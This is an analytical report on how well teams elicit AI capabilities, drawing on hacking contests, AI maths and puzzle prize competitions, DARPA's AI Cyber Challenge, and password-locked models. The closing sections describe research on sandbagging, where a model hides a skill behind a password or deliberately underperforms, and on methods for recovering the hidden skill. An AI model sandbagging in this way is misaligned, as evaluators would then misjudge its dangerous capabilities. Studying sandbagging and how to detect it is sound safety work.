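Together, the 120 AI teams solved 33 of the 36 challenges, only one more than the best team solved alone, so another team of the same kind would probably have added little. The human results show that the other three challenges were solvable, so the AI teams' failures on them reflect either a limit of the models or a shortfall in elicitation common to all the teams.

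Hack The Box also reports that AI teams in the top 5% solved challenges about four times as fast as their human counterparts. It reports that AI teams were about 1.4 times as fast across all teams, but Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that they were slightly slower on average. The overall speed figure therefore deserves little weight, though the disagreement doesn't affect the number of challenges solved.

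### When the human teams use AI as well

By 2026 it was getting hard to find a purely human field to rank an AI against. That July, an autonomous "AI Hacker" competed as a special guest in the Codegate final in Seoul. The Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology developed it with the contest's organisers, according to The Korea Times' *Mind against machine* (2026). In *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, for the Korean news site Newsway, 유 (2026) reported that it finished 18th in the general division. 유 called the result disappointing and concluded that AI could not yet beat human strategy and judgement on complex problems.

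This conclusion is shaky because, according to the same article's subheading, combining several AI models decided who won. If so, the AI Hacker lost to experts using AI, and its rank mostly measures what those experts added to their models, or how much better their set-up was. The competitors were also much stronger than in an open contest, since more than 3,300 people had entered Codegate and only a few teams reached the final. Placing 18th there may well be a better performance than placing 20th in AI vs. Humans.

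Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, a contest for corporate security teams, let teams register separate accounts for AI agents. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* found 93 such accounts across 54 teams, including 17 of the top 25 teams and 33 of the top 100. The AI agents' accounts made up 2.7% of registered accounts and submitted 4.2% of the flags.

Hack The Box says the association doesn't prove that agents put those teams at the top, and Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, points out that the teams using agents were the ones that needed help least. Only 46 of the 93 accounts were active, so some of the 17 teams may have registered an agent and never used it. The count could also be too low, since a player who runs an agent on a laptop and submits the flag personally would appear in the data as a human.

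The number of teams that solved every challenge in this series of contests rose from 2 in 2024 to 3 in 2025 and 15 in 2026. The challenges also changed each year, so Hack The Box doesn't treat the count as a fixed measure of difficulty.

Something similar happened at the BSides San Francisco contest. In 2025 only the winner came close to solving everything, but in 2026, 16 of 688 teams tied on the maximum score (Shapira, *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers*, 2026). Include Security's first-hand account of the cause, *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), says that the top ten teams had fully automated the process, with software that watched for new challenges, started several agents on each and submitted the flags. The winning system ran different models side by side, and another model passed useful discoveries between them.

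Include Security's author came 5th in 2025, playing alone, and estimates that the same performance without AI would have earned about 75th place in 2026. The author's skill presumably hadn't dropped. An AI system of fixed ability would have fallen in the rankings in the same way, so ranks from different years are not comparable. For example, Claude moved from 6th to 5th in the college defence contest, but by the second year each student team had $100 of credit to spend on Claude, according to qweary, and the attackers were using it as well.

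One answer is to keep a human-only contest for comparison. EPFL (2026), the Swiss technical university, allowed no language models at the ten-team, in-person final of its LakeCTF. Running a model on the same challenges afterwards would compare it with unaided humans, although ten strong teams are a small and unusual sample.

### What a rank adds and what it hides

A policymaker can grasp "better than 87% of the teams that solved anything" more easily than a score of 19 out of 20 on an unfamiliar test. Human results also indicate how hard each challenge was, which a raw score doesn't. But a rank combines the effects of the model, the scaffold, the amount of human help and how long the agent ran, and most contests record only the flags.

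Tang and colleagues separated the first two at a university contest with 17 new challenges. While students competed over 24 hours, the researchers ran each of four scaffolds with three Claude models on the same challenges.

| Scaffold | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed proprietary agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |

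With Sonnet 4.5, the best combination would have placed second among the human teams, for $96 in model fees. The same model in the weakest scaffold solved a quarter as many challenges. The NYU agent failed both web challenges because its network tool couldn't hold an interactive session, much the same fault that ruined Palisade's entries in Cyber Apocalypse. With the oldest model, Haiku 3.5, the scaffolds performed about equally. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a team testing a weak model could easily conclude that scaffolds don't matter and then badly underestimate the next model.

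Tang and colleagues also measured the effect of human help. They asked the makers of the proprietary agent to have it retry the five challenges it had failed, with a person watching and occasionally stepping in. It solved two more, enough for first place overall. One was a program with a graphical window, which the agent couldn't open because its environment had no display. It had spent its whole budget trying to fix this. The person told it to analyse the code without running it, supplied a password list that a firewall had blocked, and later suggested looking at more of the code. Two of these three interventions made up for faults in the environment, so a better scaffold might have achieved the same without human help.

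This makes it important to know how much help an entrant had. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025) attributes CAI's slow first hour in an industrial control systems contest to several short challenges that needed manual intervention. By contrast, claw-stack reports in *24 Hours, 40 Challenges* that its agents ran unattended for 24 hours at BearcatCTF 2026, solving 40 of 44 challenges and finishing 20th of 362 teams. Both accounts come from the systems' own developers.

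Developers can also choose which point in a contest to quote a rank from. In the industrial contest, CAI led after seven to eight hours, stopped for good at the halfway point and finished sixth. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, whose company sells the system, call this a number one ranking. In Airbnb's contest, Claude solved 13 challenges in the first hour, which put it 4th, then two more in the next two days. The final rank is a better guide to how much a system can do, which usually matters more in a test of dangerous capabilities than the speed shown by an early rank.

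Practice on similar puzzles helps both sides. Players who kept up with the AI teams in AI vs. Humans told Palisade that they already knew the standard techniques. Models can learn from an enormous collection of published solutions, and Include Security notes that easier challenges are often minor variations on old ones. A model can't have memorised the flag for a new challenge, but it may have memorised the method. Familiarity can have a large effect. On CTFusion, a benchmark Shapira cites, the success rate was 14.4% on old challenges and 6.3% on live ones. It is unclear how well such practice carries over to real attacks, since real systems are far bigger and contain no flag to confirm that the attacker has found the right thing.

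Organisers who want to keep measuring strong agents need harder contests. In April 2026, Include Security wrote that AI still couldn't solve most challenges at DEF CON and similar events on its own, though it had apparently solved the cryptography section of one of them, hxp, the previous December. By October, the security firm TrustedSec had devoted a podcast, *Three Flags and a Funeral*, to whether AI will end these competitions.

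Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues would replace Jeopardy contests with ones in which teams attack each other while defending their own systems. Agents have also started to compete against each other. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 (Machine Heart) covered 466 such matches in *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026) and complained that the high scores on existing hacking benchmarks come from agents working alone. Contests between agents stay difficult because the opponents improve. But a win only shows that one agent is better than another, so it doesn't reveal a shortfall that both share.

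## Prize contests in which teams run the same open model

Differences between the entrants' models make it harder to compare teams in hacking contests. Some prize contests largely avoid this problem. Every entry must run on the organisers' hardware without calling outside services, which excludes the big commercial models, and many teams settle on the same open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). The problems are new, and every team has the same computing budget. These contests come about as close as any existing comparison to the ideal of many teams independently eliciting one model. They fall short mainly because entrants copy one another's published code, and because trying to win a prize is slightly different from trying to find out what a model can do.

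### The third AIMO Progress Prize

The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize is a $10 million competition in mathematical AI, hosted on the data science platform Kaggle. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf et al., 2026) reports that the third round, AIMO 3, attracted more than 4,000 teams. NII's *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (2026) puts the prizes awarded at over $2.5 million.

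*SOTAのさらに先へ* (Yoshihara, 2026), a talk by a member of the team from the Japanese company Sakana AI, describes the format. The organisers wrote 110 original problems, ranging from national to International Mathematical Olympiad level. They used ten as examples and 50 for the public leaderboard during the contest, and kept the other 50 private for the final ranking. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 99,999, so software can grade it. Each entry had five hours to answer 50 problems, or about six minutes per problem, running on one Nvidia H100 data-centre processor. The problems arrived one at a time in random order. For the final ranking, the organisers ran each submission twice and averaged the scores.

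Nitarach and the Sakana AI team both used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI whose weights fill about 75 of the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. But Štefánik and colleagues list a DeepSeek-Qwen model with 8 billion parameters among the three highest-ranked models in AIMO 3, so the top rankings reflect differences between models as well as between teams.

The leaderboard already showed 38 out of 50 by 1 December 2025, according to a mathematics forum post, *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (Deleted User 968128, 2025). The same post gives the prize for reaching 47 as about $1.59 million. Nobody won it, according to *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify* (Nakago, 2026), a talk by another member of the Sakana AI team. The top leaderboard score was about 46 by April 2026.

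### Twenty-one runs of one entry

Nitarach's 21 unchanged runs were entries in this contest. For each problem, gpt-oss-120b made eight attempts in parallel and could use Python for calculations. If four attempts agreed on an answer, the software stopped the rest. Otherwise it took a vote, giving more weight to attempts in which the model was more confident. The runs scored from 34 to 42 out of 50, with an average of 39.3 and a standard deviation of 1.7.

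Nitarach then tried to beat this baseline. Eight attempts with one prompt might all make the same mistake, so he gave different attempts different strategies, such as trying small cases first or working backwards from the constraints. Two mixtures of strategies scored 40 and a third scored 38. Using a single alternative strategy for all eight attempts gave 36, 37 or 39. A prompt that told the model to write code first scored 41, but two repeats scored 38 and 34. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, didn't reliably help either.

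Nitarach concludes that prompt diversity makes the entry worse and that "model capability dominates". The evidence for the first claim is weak. Nitarach ran most of the changes only once, and nearly all the scores are within two standard deviations of the baseline mean. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of two problems, Nitarach would have needed about eight runs of each change, even with 21 baseline runs for comparison, and the contest allowed 42 submissions in total. The experiments do show that none of these prompts produced a large improvement.

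The proposed explanation is weaker still. Nitarach argues that different prompts had nothing to fix, because the correlation between attempts was already negative on all 19 problems where it could be calculated. But the formula estimates the average success rate and the correlation from the same attempts at one problem, and it simplifies to

−1/(*N* − 1)

where *N* is the number of attempts. The result doesn't depend on how many attempts succeeded, as long as some did and some didn't. Three attempts always give −0.5 and eight always give −0.143, which are the values in the paper. The calculation therefore says nothing about whether the model repeats its mistakes.

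The comparison between models is more reliable. With eight attempts per problem, gpt-oss-20b solved an average of 31 problems over three runs, about eight fewer than the larger gpt-oss model. Allowing it 32 attempts lowered the score to 26, because each attempt then had less time. Yet the same table includes an elicitation failure. Nemotron-14B solved 3 of 50 problems, which Nitarach attributes to a formatting mismatch rather than the model's ability. Prompts and settings seem to matter a great deal until an entry works properly, and little after that.

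### How much of the top score could be luck

If scores are normally distributed, the best of 21 runs of Nitarach's unchanged entry should be about 1.89 standard deviations above the mean, or 42.5. Nitarach's best run scored 42. If every team in a field the size of AIMO 3 had submitted that same entry, so that scores differed only by chance, the expected best score would be much higher.

| Hypothetical field, all running the same entry | Expected best score out of 50 |
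|---|---|
| 21 runs | 42.5 |
| 400 teams, one run each | 44.3 |
| 4,000 teams, one run each | 45.5 |
| 4,000 teams, 42 runs each | 46.9 |
| 4,000 teams, each scored on the average of two runs | 43.7 |

If thousands of teams had entered the baseline, luck could easily have produced the top leaderboard score of about 46, so that score is poor evidence that anyone had elicited much more from the model than Nitarach did on an average run. The last row shows that averaging in the organisers' second run would take nearly two problems off the luckiest team's score, if the private problems were as hard as the public ones.

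These forecasts extrapolate the normal curve far beyond the data. The figure of 45.5 depends on the curve's shape 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of the 21 runs was only 1.6 above it. The shape also seems wrong. The worst run, at 34, was 3.1 standard deviations below the mean, and a normal curve would produce a run that low in only a few per cent of sets of 21. Without that run, the mean would be 39.6 and the standard deviation about 1.2, and the forecast for 4,000 teams would fall to 44.

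Real teams weren't equally good either. Many of the 4,000 presumably had much weaker entries, which would lower the forecast. Others deliberately made their entries more variable, which would raise it. Nakago explains that a team could, for example, limit the time its entry spent on a hard problem and hope that one of the first few attempts was right. This lowers the average score but makes very high scores more likely, and only very high scores win prizes. By Nakago's estimate, if 200 participants submit a high-variance entry, about four of them will reach 45, while a steadier entry with a better average has almost no chance of winning. To have that 2% chance of reaching 45, an entry averaging 39.3 would need a standard deviation of about 2.8 problems, compared with Nitarach's 1.7.

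Nakago reports that the ranking changed a lot when the private scores came out, which supports the view that luck was important. The best-scoring public notebook also had high variance. The Kaggle user nihilistic neuralnet wrote that notebook and had also developed the pipeline that Nitarach's baseline builds on, so many entries were probably variations on one piece of software.

Some teams did make real improvements. Nakago shows the submission histories of other participants who raised their average score and reduced its variance. The top score doesn't distinguish this kind of progress from luck. Nakago suggests letting entries see all 50 problems at the start, which would remove much of the luck in managing time.

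### Selection loss

The AIMO organisers ran gpt-oss-120b themselves and checked its attempts against the answer key. According to Nitarach, its pass@20 on the private set was about 45.5 out of 50 (95% confidence interval 43 to 48). Its pass@100 was about 49. Across the public and private sets together, only one problem remained unsolved. Nakago, citing the same analysis, says an open model reached 47 with 20 attempts, a figure that may refer to the public set.

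So the model could produce nearly all the right answers, but teams couldn't reliably pick them out. Nitarach calls this selection loss, meaning that the correct answer is among the attempts but a wrong answer is chosen because it appears more often.

Voting over many attempts can make an entry less likely to be right than a single attempt would be. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time, the same wrong answer 40% of the time, and various other answers the rest of the time. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts is right is 99.9%. But if an entry takes 100 attempts and submits the most common answer, its chance of being right falls from 30% for a single attempt to about 11%, and it falls further with more attempts.

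Nitarach gives the selection loss as six points, but the difference between the best voting score, 42, and the pass@20 score, 45.5, is 3.5. The six may have come from the average run, which was 6.2 points below pass@20. The two scores also seem to come from different problems, since Nitarach's are from the leaderboard during the contest and the organisers' pass@20 score is for the private set. And pass@20 allows 20 attempts, whereas the entry made at most eight, so part of the difference would remain even with perfect selection.

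| Result | Problems solved out of 50 | Problem set | How the answer was chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitarach's average run | 39.3 | apparently public | vote among up to 8 attempts |
| Nitarach's best run | 42 | apparently public | vote among up to 8 attempts |
| Sakana AI's final entry | 41.5 | private | vote |
| Organisers' pass@20 | 45.5 | private | answer key, 20 attempts |
| Organisers' pass@100 | 49 | apparently private | answer key, 100 attempts |

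Sakana AI's result allows a fairer comparison because its final entry ran on the private set. The entry used a fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b and averaged 41.5 over the two official runs, 4 problems below the original model's pass@20.

The team's own tests on 285 other problems give a larger estimate. With Python available, the original model was right on 72.6% of single attempts. A majority vote among eight attempts was right on 77.9% of problems, and at least one of 16 attempts was right on 92.3%. The last two figures differ by 14.4 percentage points, or about 7 problems in a set of 50. This still compares eight attempts with 16, but both figures are for the same model and problems.

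Fine-tuning barely narrowed that gap. The team trained the model on 22,287 worked solutions from stronger open models, making ten passes through them on 32 processors. The majority vote improved from 77.9% to 78.6%, about two problems out of 285, while the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts fell slightly. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems and training rewards correct answers, gave almost the same result. Yoshihara concludes that fine-tuning made the model more consistent but didn't widen the range of problems it could solve. After two passes, the majority vote had dropped to 75.9%, and it overtook the original model only after ten. A team with less time might have stopped early and concluded that fine-tuning was harmful.

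The Sakana AI team considered two better ways to choose among answers but used neither. In GenSelect, a method from the winning team of the previous round, the model compares several candidate solutions and picks one. Sakana AI estimated that this could add up to 8 points, but found the results too variable. The other method asks the model to combine several complete solutions into a better one. Its expected gain was nearly 17%, but the solutions took up too much of the model's limited context. The team focused on speed instead. It used speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large one checks them. This cut a practice run from 342 minutes to 253 without changing the quality of the output. Without it, the entry would have missed the five-hour limit.

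This is one of the few cases in which anyone has measured part of a shared shortfall. Most AIMO 3 teams used some form of voting, so they lost many of the same problems in the same way. Only the organisers' separate experiment with an answer key revealed the loss. How much of the shortfall counts as headroom depends on the budget. A typical run may not be able to score 45.5 within five hours and without the answers, and no entry under the contest's rules could count on scoring 49. With a week of computing time, some of the better selection methods would become practical.

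For dangerous capabilities such as hacking, where success is easy to recognise, pass@20 is the relevant figure, and a voting score would underestimate the risk. On a task such as planning a long experiment, where a wrong answer may look as good as a right one, the voting score is probably closer to what a user would get.

The pass@*k* figures can also be too high, because the organisers checked only final answers. A model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and 100 attempts give it many chances to do so. A model that had narrowed the answer to a few hundred plausible values could often hit the right one by luck. Purely random guessing would have little effect, since 100 guesses among 100,000 possible answers would succeed on only one problem in a thousand.

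### The best team against every team combined

A team from Nvidia won AIMO 2 by solving 34 of the 50 private problems, after spending the last days of the contest disappointed by its lack of progress on the public ones. NVIDIA's *Math Test?* says that the team's entry had five hours on four L4 processors, which are much less powerful than an H100. Nitarach reports that the team had trained its model on 540,000 problems and made 64 attempts at each contest problem.

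According to Nitarach, commercial models solved all 50 of the same problems in a March 2025 evaluation by OpenAI and the AIMO Prize when given enough computing power. The 16-problem difference doesn't show how many more problems the Nvidia team could have solved with its own model, because the commercial systems had stronger models and bigger budgets. But AI systems of the time could solve every problem, so broken problems don't explain the low winning score.

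The winner can also be compared with the combined score of all the teams, which counts a problem as solved if any team solved it. This comparison needs no commercial model and is easy to calculate from the contest's records. But in a contest with thousands of entrants, the combined score behaves like pass@*k* with a very large *k*. If a typical entry solved a given problem once in a thousand runs, at least one of 4,000 teams would solve it about 98% of the time. Even if all 4,000 teams guessed at random, at least one would find a given AIMO 3 answer about 4% of the time.

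A combined score may therefore be high because different teams found methods that suit different problems, in which case a single team could do better by learning from the others. Or the teams may be using much the same method and getting lucky on different problems, in which case there is little to learn. Running one entry as many times as there are teams would help distinguish these explanations. If the repeated runs together solve nearly as many problems as all the teams did, differences in method added little. The organisers' pass@100 for gpt-oss-120b suggests this would happen in AIMO 3, because the model had already solved about 49 of the 50 problems at least once without special preparation.

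### The first ARC Prize 2026 milestone

A second contest, the ARC Prize 2026 competition on ARC-AGI-3, tested whether elaborate scaffolds help when the hardware is fixed. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles that resemble video games. The competition ran from March to November, with two milestone prizes. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* states that entries have no internet access during evaluation and that teams must publish their code to be eligible for prizes.

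ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes the three entries that won in the first round, which closed on 30 June.

| Place | Entry | Model | How it plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | The Duck, by Tufa Labs | Qwen 3.6 27B | writes and runs Python code to examine the game and act |
| 2nd | Reki | Gemma-4-31B | looks at images of the game and chooses the next one to four actions |
| 3rd | forge, by Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad | Gemma-4-31B | looks at images of the game and chooses an action |

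Murad built forge with options to generate multiple candidate actions, use an arbiter to score them and choose one, and tell the model to prefer safe or reversible moves when unsure. Its best run had all of these options switched off. Tufa Labs similarly found that the model in The Duck played worse with hand-crafted tools than when it improvised. The team credited its gains to better base models and to letting the model see images as well as text.

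One explanation is that producing and judging several candidate actions takes more calls to the model, which on fixed hardware may leave less time for playing, much as 32 attempts per problem hurt gpt-oss-20b in AIMO 3. With a larger compute budget, the same extra steps might help. Forge's best run may also simply have been lucky. Murad warned that tests on the public games predicted leaderboard scores poorly, which makes it hard to tune a scaffold or to know which parts of it work.

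The choice of model seems to have mattered more. Both Reki and forge started from an official template that used gpt-oss-120b. ARC Prize's *gpt oss kaggle* warns that this model runs slowly on the contest's hardware, and advises entrants to consult it only at selected moments and show it only the last couple of steps. The two entrants replaced it with a model about a quarter of the size that could look at the game directly. A team that kept the template's model and worked on the prompts instead might have concluded that open models were worse at these games than they are.

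The second and third entries are also too similar to count as two independent attempts, because they share a template, a model and a basic way of playing. The Duck's first-place approach of writing code was the only real alternative among the winners.

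## Tests where the true ceiling is known

The organisers of AIMO 3 could measure part of what their entrants missed because they had an answer key and could run the model a hundred times on each problem. Another way to measure what entrants miss is to hide something on purpose and see who finds it. Similarly, a laboratory that tests water for lead also tests a positive control, which is a sample to which it has added lead. If that result comes back negative, the laboratory can't trust its other negative results.

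In elicitation, a positive control is a case whose answer the organisers already know. Counting how often teams find that answer estimates *q*₁, the success rate in Kaur's formula, and can also reveal a shortfall that the teams share.

To create tests with a known ceiling, organisers have planted bugs in software, and researchers have trained models to hide a skill. The number of planted bugs is only an upper limit on the ceiling, because it may be impossible for any system to find them all within the budget. Researchers can estimate the ceiling more directly for a hidden skill by unlocking the model and measuring how well it performs.

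### Bugs planted for the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Entrants built systems that find and repair security bugs in open-source software without human help. Seven of the 42 entrants reached the 2025 final.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), several of whom belonged to the winning team, analysed the final in *SoK* using the teams' code, the organisers' records and discussions with every finalist. The final lasted about 143 hours, and each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for commercial language models. The organisers had put 63 bugs into real programs, such as the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. Most were made by hand and inspired by past bugs, but a few were genuine bugs found during preparation. For 30 of the bugs, the systems only had to search a given set of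 recent code changes. The other 33 could be anywhere in the program. To prove a find, a system had to submit an input that triggered the bug, usually by making the program crash.

Together the seven teams found 54 of the 63 planted bugs, or 86%, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA had first announced a total of 70, which made the same 54 bugs 77%, and later corrected it to 63.

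The counts and spending for each team come from Kim, Han and colleagues (2025), in *ATLANTIS*, the winning team's technical report.

| Team | Final rank | Bugs found | Spending on language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 1 | 43 | $29,400 |
| Trail of Bits | 2 | 28 | $21,100 |
| Theori | 3 | 34 | $11,500 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 4 | 28 | $12,200 |
| Shellphish | 5 | 28 | $2,900 |
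| 42-b3yond-6ug | 6 | 41 | $1,100 |
| Lacrosse | 7 | 1 | $700 |

Teams also scored for real bugs that nobody had planted, and these counts may include some of them, so each count is an upper bound on the planted bugs that team found. The best team found at most 43 of the 63 planted bugs (68%). It missed at least 11 that other teams found, plus 9 that no team found.

### Why the finalists found different numbers

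Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to whether each system kept running, which had little to do with how well the teams elicited their models. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on but stopped gaining points about halfway through, most likely because Wireshark's compiled test programs needed about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's main scheduling computer ran out of memory, after which the system did nothing except submit more than 1,200 inputs for a single bug. Team Atlanta won even though its system silently failed on every challenge based on the document library Apache POI, which contained seven of the planted bugs.

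The ranking is also a poor guide to who found the most bugs. 42-b3yond-6ug found almost as many as the winner but finished sixth, mainly because it lost most of its repair points to a fault in its submission software. Repairing a bug earned up to 6 points and finding one only up to 2, so a team trying to win had reason to focus on repairs. The number of bugs found is therefore a better measure than the score of how well the AI systems in the final find bugs.

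The counts don't measure the language models' contribution either. Every team used fuzzing, a conventional technique in which software feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs until one makes it crash. Zhang and colleagues report that parallel fuzzing alone could find 34 of the 63 planted bugs. The finalists found 22 that it could not, which Zhang and colleagues credit largely to language models. One of these bugs could be triggered only by a correctly structured spreadsheet, and others could be reached only through a particular text pattern or a layer of compression. Random inputs rarely meet such requirements, but a model can read the code and work out what input the program expects.

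42-b3yond-6ug relied mainly on fuzzing and conventional program analysis, and used language models only in supporting roles such as writing starting inputs. It came second in bugs found and spent about a twentieth as much on models as Trail of Bits, which found 28. Teams' spending on language models roughly matched the final ranking but poorly predicted how many bugs they found.

The teams also chose different models. Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* lists the three that each team used most. Team Atlanta's were o4-mini, GPT-4o and o3, and Trail of Bits' were Claude Sonnet 4 and two versions of GPT-4.1. The spread from 1 to 43 therefore reflects differences in models, conventional tools and reliability as well as elicitation, and the published counts can't separate them.

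No team used its full budget, and five of the seven spent less than a quarter of their model credits. Several systems broke down with most of their money unspent, so the best score within the stated budget could probably have been higher.

### What all seven teams missed

If the teams' failures had been independent, almost no bug would have escaped all seven teams. Team Atlanta, for example, missed 20 of the 63 bugs, Theori 29, and Trail of Bits 35. Multiplying the seven miss rates gives a 0.9% chance that every team would miss a given bug, so the expected number missed by all of them is about 0.5. Nine bugs actually escaped every team. Even if five of each team's finds were unplanted bugs, the expected number would be only about 1.5.

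A failure by all seven teams is therefore weaker evidence that a bug is absent than it would be if the teams were independent. Suppose a program has an even chance of containing one bug like those in the final, and all seven systems search it and find nothing. If the teams were independent, the chance that the bug is there would be under 1%. But all seven missed 9 of the 63 planted bugs, and at that rate the chance is 12.5%.

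Some bugs were simply hard. Two in curl required encrypted or similarly transformed inputs, and the language models kept making mistakes in the calculations. The PDF library PDFBox contained several bugs that made the program hang or run out of memory. A hang gives few clues about which bug caused it, and one easily triggered hang kept interrupting the search for other bugs.

Other misses came from ordinary mistakes that several teams shared. One bug in the Linux system software systemd caused a crash only on the second run. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, but systems that checked theirs only once discarded valid finds. By subtraction, the teams together missed two of the 34 bugs that plain fuzzing could find. Another bug showed up only with a particular error detector, which only Trail of Bits used successfully. Without that team's result, the bug would have seemed as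 unreachable as the encrypted ones.

The final also partly tests capture-recapture, which estimates the total number of bugs from the overlap between two teams' finds. Team Atlanta and 42-b3yond-6ug found 43 and 41 bugs. If all of these were planted, the two teams must have shared at least 30, because the seven teams together found only 54 planted bugs. The estimate would then be at most 43 × 41 / 30, or about 59, which is below the true 63. A larger overlap would lower it further. With 35 shared bugs, the estimate would be about 50, fewer than the teams actually found. This fits the expectation that the method gives a rough minimum when some bugs are easy for everyone. But if four of each team's finds were unplanted, the highest possible estimate would be about 66, and the totals alone would no longer show that the method falls short.

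### Models that hide a skill behind a password

A planted bug tests a whole system, but researchers can test elicitation more directly with a password-locked model, which performs well only when the prompt contains a particular password. The elicitation team has to recover the model's skill without knowing the password. Researchers can then compare the team's result with the ceiling, which is the model's score when the prompt includes the password.

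Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) reported the early experiments with such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They locked a model by fine-tuning it to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. In the programming task, for instance, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to imitate the poor code of one with 1 billion. They locked models on programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining errors in code, then tried to unlock them with further training.

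The results depended on what the team had to train with:

| Training material | How much of the skill came back |
|---|---|
| Good worked examples | Nearly all of it in programming, mathematics and multiple choice, but not in explaining errors |
| Examples from a weaker model | Some of it, with a score above the weaker model's but below the ceiling |
| Weak examples plus a way to recognise good answers | Most of it, if the weak examples were good enough to start from |

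On tasks with long answers, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a whole program.

In the error-explaining task, the score remained far below the ceiling even with good examples. Greenblatt and colleagues think this is because the strong version of the model had learned the task through reinforcement learning and gave better answers than the examples. When they trained on the strong model's own answers instead, the score nearly reached the ceiling. A real elicitation team wouldn't have those answers, since producing them requires the skill the team is trying to recover.

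This is the most worrying failure for dangerous capabilities. If a model can do something better than any human expert, nobody can write examples as good as its best work. Adding more of the weaker examples did not close the gap. Reinforcement learning could help, but only if the model sometimes produces a decent attempt and someone can recognise it.

More surprisingly, unlocking one skill often unlocked others. Training on examples of one type of problem also improved the model's answers on other types, including ones that Greenblatt and colleagues had locked with different passwords. That is encouraging for a team that doesn't know exactly what a model can do. But all the locks were made the same way, which may be why training that weakened one also weakened the others. When skills go unseen for unrelated reasons, training on one might not reveal the others.

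When a team recovers a skill through training, it also has to determine whether it found the skill or taught it. A password-locked model helps because it definitely had the skill before training, and one example is very unlikely to teach a model to program. With hundreds of examples, the team should also train a model that lacks the skill and see whether it improves as much. Kaur's formula shows why this control matters, because if a method succeeds 90% of the time whether or not a model has the capability, a failure provides no evidence about whether the model has it.

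### Harder locks and blind tests

A password lock might be unusually easy to remove, because the training may change little more than the model's choice of words. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026) therefore also uses a second type of lock, which adds "circuit breaking" to a password-locked model. Circuit breaking trains the model's internal activity, as well as its output, to differ when the password is absent. This is assumed to make the skill harder to recover.

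The paper's recovery method changes the model's attention heads, which pass information between words in a text. It finds the heads involved in hiding the skill by comparing the model when it hides the skill with the model when it answers honestly. An evaluator who knew the password would not need elicitation, so the method produces the honest answers with a prefill instead, which means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting it continue. Prefilling needs no training or worked examples and recovers part of the skill by itself. A team without good examples can therefore try it, provided the team has enough access to write part of the answer. Changing the attention heads requires much deeper access.

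How much the team knows also affects the result. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) used ten specially prepared models and one team of investigators to study sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Training recovered hidden performance, but the investigators tried several other promising techniques only after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging. The paper acknowledges that success at that stage is weak evidence that the techniques would have worked without that knowledge.

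Ten models are also too few to measure a success rate well. Even if a team recovered the skill from all ten, its true success rate could be as low as 74% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a new model thought 50% likely to have the capability would still be 21% likely to have it after one failed attempt.

### How well the controls represent real capabilities

Some of the planted bugs were probably easier to find than natural ones. The finalists found 22 that plain fuzzing could not, and 15 of these were in the challenges that pointed to recent code changes. Those changes were no more than about 1,400 lines long, while the changes without a planted bug ran from 3,200 lines to over a million. A few bugs were artificial backdoors labelled with the word "flag", as in a hacking contest. However, *AIxCC curl details* (2025) describes the flaws injected into curl as "actual and perhaps even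 realistic".

Other planted bugs may have been harder than most natural ones, since programmers rarely put a memory error behind a layer of encryption by accident. The same systems also found real bugs, which is better evidence that their ability carries over to natural bugs. DARPA counted 18 during the final, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. Channel Dive reports that the finalists had found 83 more in over 30 projects, including Android and Linux, by the time a follow-up programme ended in March 2026. But nobody knows how many real bugs the systems missed, so the 86% success rate on planted bugs can't be compared with a rate for real ones.

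Password-locked models can also be harder or easier to elicit than ordinary under-elicited models. They can be harder because the lock is trained to suppress a skill, so prompts that fail to remove it might still work on a model that simply misunderstood the task. They can be easier because they already have the complete skill, and a few examples can bring it back. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* warns that such models may be easier to elicit than ones that underperform because of goals they developed in training. Fine-tuning a locked model also doesn't test the effects of missing tools, short budgets or poor scaffolds, which caused most of the shortfalls in the hacking and coding tests. Greenblatt and colleagues explicitly leave out gains from tools and scaffolds.

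Neither control tests whether a team would think to look for a capability, because the finalists knew they were looking for bugs that a test program could trigger, and Greenblatt and colleagues knew which skills they had locked. In a more demanding control, the organisers would lock one of many possible skills, mix the locked models with ordinary ones, and not tell the teams which models were locked or which skill was missing. This would still only cover skills the organisers had thought of.

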